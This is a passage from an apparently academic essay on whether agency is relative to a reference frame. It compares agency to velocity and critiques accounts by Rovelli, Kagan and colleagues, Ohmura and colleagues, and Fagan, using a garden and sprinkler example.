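Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices "arbitrary". Their examples support this if they mean that the system doesn't determine the choice. If they mean that there is no reason to prefer one choice to another, they need a further argument. Their own discussion counts against that claim, because they suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, which assumes that some frames are better than others.

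Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, distinguish these meanings in a debate about whether computation could produce consciousness. Some choices only label the system, as when one reads the same sequence of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices, and neither reading can be wrong about the circuit. Choosing a boundary, variables and possible interventions is different because these choices lead to predictions that can fail.

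For example, one modeller might record the position of Jones's tap and another the temperature of its handle, which rises when he grips it. Both records help predict when the grass gets wet. But warming the handle with a hair dryer would not water the grass, so a model in which the handle's warmth causes the watering is wrong. Swapping the names "open" and "shut" for the tap's positions could never cause such an error.

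Testing can still leave several acceptable descriptions. Ma and Kanai point out that a heart is a pump, an endocrine organ and an electrical oscillator, and that this doesn't make it a creation of whoever describes it. Likewise, the thermostat may be a good system to study both with and without its heater.

Standards for meaningful goals are harder to test, since calling a rock's goal meaningless yields no predictions about the rock. But excluding some goals isn't just a matter of taste. Jørgensen and colleagues point out, for instance, that a goal every outcome satisfies equally yields no informative predictions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is more pessimistic about measuring goals and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

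### The comparison with velocity

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where velocity is the standard example. Suppose Jones walks towards the tap at 1 metre per second while a train passes in the same direction at 30 metres per second. His velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the garden and 1 − 30 = −29 metres per second relative to the train. Both answers are equally correct, and nobody can measure his velocity without choosing something to measure it against.

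Velocity is still objective, because any person or machine that uses the train as the reference will get −29. Measuring it this way isn't circular either, because one can choose the train without knowing how fast Jones is walking. Some facts are also the same in both frames. If a cat follows Jones at half a metre per second, he pulls away from it at half a metre per second, measured from either the garden or the train. Agency could similarly depend on a frame and still be objective.

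However, physicists can define a frame exactly and convert velocities from one frame to another by subtraction, whereas no similar rule converts judgments about agency. The consistency condition for higher-level models comes closest, since it relates a detailed model to a summary of it, but nobody can recover the details from the summary. It is also unclear which facts about agency, if any, stay the same in every frame.

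The garden and the train are equally good frames for velocity, but a frame for agency can lead to false predictions, so the choice of frame is less arbitrary for agency in this respect.

Two of Abel and colleagues' four commitments are also not much like frames, because deciding which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation settles what the words mean. People can agree on Jones's height in centimetres and still disagree about whether he is tall, because they use different cut-offs. Similarly, people who disagree about whether the sprinkler controller is adaptive can agree that its output varies with the weather and that its rule stays the same.

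The comparison matters most for the circularity objection. We must identify Jones before we can measure his velocity, and choosing the train as a reference doesn't help us identify him. A frame for agency includes the boundary around the candidate, so it can help determine whether the candidate is an agent but not where the agent ends.

### Frames made exact

Later work precisely defines parts of a frame. Jørgensen and colleagues, who cite Abel and colleagues, define an agent relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. The notion of rationality specifies which policies a rational agent with that utility function could adopt in each situation. The same variable can be an agent under one notion of rationality but not another.

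*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines agency relative to five choices: what counts as outside, which higher-level labels count as objects, how much time an action is given to make a difference, how long an object must last, and what policy maintains it. The time given to an action matters because, for example, a cat asleep on the lawn may have no effect on the garden within a second but a large one within an hour. The paper denies that this dependence is an arbitrary observer effect, because the choices help specify the model under study. It compares systems only under the same choices.

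In quantum physics, *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) defines an agent as just a grouping of an input and an output, so dividing the same system into different parts produces different agents. The division is mathematically exact, but these agents don't need to have goals or adapt. None of these three works attempts the general proof that Abel and colleagues left for future work.

### Agents as gaps in a physical account

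Five years before Abel and colleagues, the physicist Carlo Rovelli had made agency relative to a description in a different way. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) defines an agent as the system whose physical links a given account neglects. For example, a physicist can explain how a gas heats up when it is compressed, whether a person pushes a piston or wind forces air down a mountain. The explanation of the gas is the same in both cases, and it treats the person or the wind as an agent because it leaves out what caused the push.

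This sense of "agent" is very broad, so Rovelli distinguishes several kinds. A meteorite hitting the Moon is an external agent in an account of the Moon's surface. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because we could reconstruct how it works. A man deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, because his internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

An independent agent can choose without breaking any physical law. At a coarse-grained level, Jones standing by the kitchen door is a single state, but many arrangements of particles are compatible with it. Some lead him to turn on the tap, and others lead him to go back to bed. The coarse-grained state therefore has more than one possible future, even if the particles obey deterministic laws. Rovelli concludes that agency belongs to the coarse-grained picture and makes no sense at the microscopic level.

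Rovelli's minimal model of a choice is a warm body that occasionally touches one of several cooler ones. If there are eight cooler bodies, each contact selects one of eight alternatives by warming one of them, producing log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The flow of heat increases entropy, and Rovelli argues that this increase must be large enough to account for the information. The entropy increase also explains why choices affect the future and not the past. However, the warm body has no goals, so the model would not distinguish a gardener from a hot stone.

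In a causal graph, Rovelli's agent resembles a variable with no arrows leading into it. Kenton and colleagues instead look for an arrow from the way the world works to the agent's policy. If a neuroscientist explained exactly how Jones responds to dry grass, this would confirm that Jones is an agent on their definition, but Rovelli would no longer call him an independent one. Rovelli's distinction therefore depends on what observers can work out, as it did for Nozick's Martians, whereas velocity relative to a train doesn't depend on anybody's knowledge.

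### Looking for agency in the system itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence in a footnote in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that it would make agency a property of perspective, not of the system, and therefore not objective. The comparison with velocity partly answers this objection, because velocity is objective even though it is relative to a frame. The objection is stronger if the choice of frame is arbitrary.

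Their alternative sorts systems by how they turn inputs into outputs. In these equations, I is the input, R is the output, ε is random noise and t is time.

- Class I: R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t). The output is the input multiplied by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). A fixed rule T can reshape the input and may use a memory of earlier inputs.
- Class III: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), where the next rule, T_(t+1), is G(T_t, R(t)). The system's own output changes the rule it will use next.

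A sprinkler controller that waters after three dry days would be in Class II. It would be in Class III if its past waterings changed how many dry days it waits for. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III isn't enough.

They illustrate the classes with three computer simulations and no measurements of real devices. The Class I example is a thermostatic switch. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. The Class III example is a memristor that also slowly adjusts its sensitivity and baseline in response to its own activity. They compare the three in several ways:

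1. They plot output against input while the input rises and falls. The switch produces straight lines, because it has no memory. The ordinary memristor traces the same loop again and again, and the adaptive one traces a loop that drifts.
2. They fit a straight line to the inputs and outputs in a four-second window, then move the window along by about a second and repeat. The slope shows how strongly the system responds. It settles to a constant for the ordinary memristor, but rises for the adaptive one as the input speeds up.
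3. They measure the delay between a reversal of the input and a reversal of the output. The delay is zero for the switch, constant for the ordinary memristor and growing for the adaptive one.

The thermostat is a poor test case. The simulated thermostat turns on and off on a regular schedule, whatever its input, so it behaves more like a timer. The paper also lists on/off thermostats as Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as Class II, though a bang-bang thermostat is an on/off thermostat.

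More fundamentally, the line between Class II and Class III depends on how one describes the system. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its resistance changes but the equations governing the change do not. The same is true of the adaptive memristor if we count its sensitivity and baseline as part of its memory. In general, the update rule G never changes, so we can treat the current rule T_t as part of the system's memory. Any Class III system of this kind then becomes a fixed rule with memory, which is Class II. Abel and colleagues described this same choice about adaptivity.

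The measurements are objective in the way that velocity is, since anyone who uses the same input, output and recording period will see the same loop drift. But an ordinary memristor also drifts until it settles, so the choice of recording period matters. Someone also has to identify the system and its inputs and outputs, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy.

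### A separate law for the "I"

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and colleagues at the University of Tokyo also want agency to be a feature of the system. They object that researchers who interpret systems from outside, including Kenton and colleagues, may reach different answers depending on the level of agency they assume. They look instead for a mechanism inside the system that starts its actions.

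They begin by proving that coarse-graining alone can't provide one. Let x be some physical quantities, v other quantities that affect them, and X a higher-level description computed from x by a function b. Suppose the physical law appears to depend on the higher level:

next (x, v) = p(x, v, X), where X = b(x).

Replacing X with b(x) gives a law that mentions only x and v, so the higher level has no influence of its own.

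Ohmura and colleagues therefore add a list of numbers, c, that specifies an equation between higher-level functions. Feedback adjusts the physical quantities until the equation holds. The list changes according to a separate law, P, which they identify with the "I" that initiates actions.

For example, suppose one function doubles a number and another adds x to it, where x is the position of a motor. The list might require the two functions to give the same result in either order. Starting from 1, doubling and then adding gives 2 + x, while adding and then doubling gives 2 + 2x. These are equal only if x is 0, so feedback moves the motor to 0. If P then changes the list to require that doubling twice equals adding once, the equation first becomes 4 = 1 + x, and feedback then moves the motor to 3.

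Ohmura and colleagues stipulate the higher level in this model rather than finding it. Any real machine of this kind must store the list in something physical, such as memory cells. If x includes those cells, the list becomes a function of x, and the earlier proof shows that it has no separate influence. The researchers avoid this by leaving the list out of x and assuming that it has its own law. They say that the system still obeys physics, and that the laws of its components alone don't determine what it does. The laws governing an ordinary computer's chips don't specify which program it is running either, but the physical state of its memory does.

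An engineer who built such a controller could point to the list and to the program that changes it. Someone studying an unfamiliar brain would get little help, because Ohmura and colleagues say it is unclear how to intervene on such states in a brain. They also set aside the question of how a system determines its own boundary. In their model, the body and the environment together form the lower level, which several agents may share. The important division in the model is between levels, not at Jones's skin.

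### Choosing the boundary by its score

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to derive the boundary. Fagan scores each candidate in two ways:

χ = work caused ÷ information irreversibly erased

κ = work caused ÷ information processed but preserved

Fagan calls χ intelligence and κ consciousness, though κ is a physical quantity with no reference to experience. "Work caused" is the physical change in the environment beyond what would have happened if the system had been passive. Information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

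Each candidate is a connected physical system, together with a choice of which internal variables affect the environment, which environmental variables affect the system, and how to group the system's microscopic states into internal states. The environment may influence the system only through the boundary variables, and the grouping must keep the distinctions the system needs for prediction and control. The agent is the candidate that maximises both scores.

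Suppose a sprinkler controller causes 600 joules of work and erases 200 nats, giving χ = 3. Widening the boundary to include a camera that records passing cars adds 100 nats of erasure and no work. χ falls to 2, so the search would leave out the camera. Nobody has to recognise the controller as an agent first, so this is a direct attempt to answer the circularity objection.

It isn't clear that the highest-scoring system would be an agent, though. Both scores rise when a system produces the same effect with less information, so a switch that stores one bit and starts a large machine may outscore the person who flips it. The two scores can also be highest for different boundaries. If one candidate has χ = 3 and κ = 1 and another has χ = 2 and κ = 4, neither maximises both. Fagan can count only the work that serves a goal, but somebody outside the system then has to specify the goal.

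An exhaustive search would also be infeasible in a garden of 300,000 cubes, as it was for effective information. Fagan's calculation of work assumes a stationary boundary, so it would need extending to handle one that moves with Jones as he goes to the tap.

Fagan calls identifying the system "a fundamental modelling decision" and says that both scores are relative to a boundary and a scale, so the proposal is compatible with frame-dependence. Abel and colleagues asked for a principle for choosing a frame, and the proposal offers one.

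| Account | What it takes as given | What it derives | Are agents among its primitives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | A boundary, causal variables, and standards for goals and adaptation | Whether the system inside the boundary is an agent | No, but the boundary already picks out the candidate |
| Rovelli | Coarse-grained variables and a decision about which physical links to ignore | How choices fit with physical law, why they affect the future, and how much entropy they require | No; an agent is a physical system that an account describes incompletely |
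| Kagan and colleagues | A system with its inputs, outputs and internal states | Its class, and so whether it could be an agent | No |
| Ohmura and colleagues | Higher-level functions, a list specifying equations between them, and a law that changes the list | How that law can affect the physical level | In effect yes, because the law stands for the "I" |
| Fagan | Physical dynamics, a measure of work and two scores to maximise | The boundary and the internal states | No |
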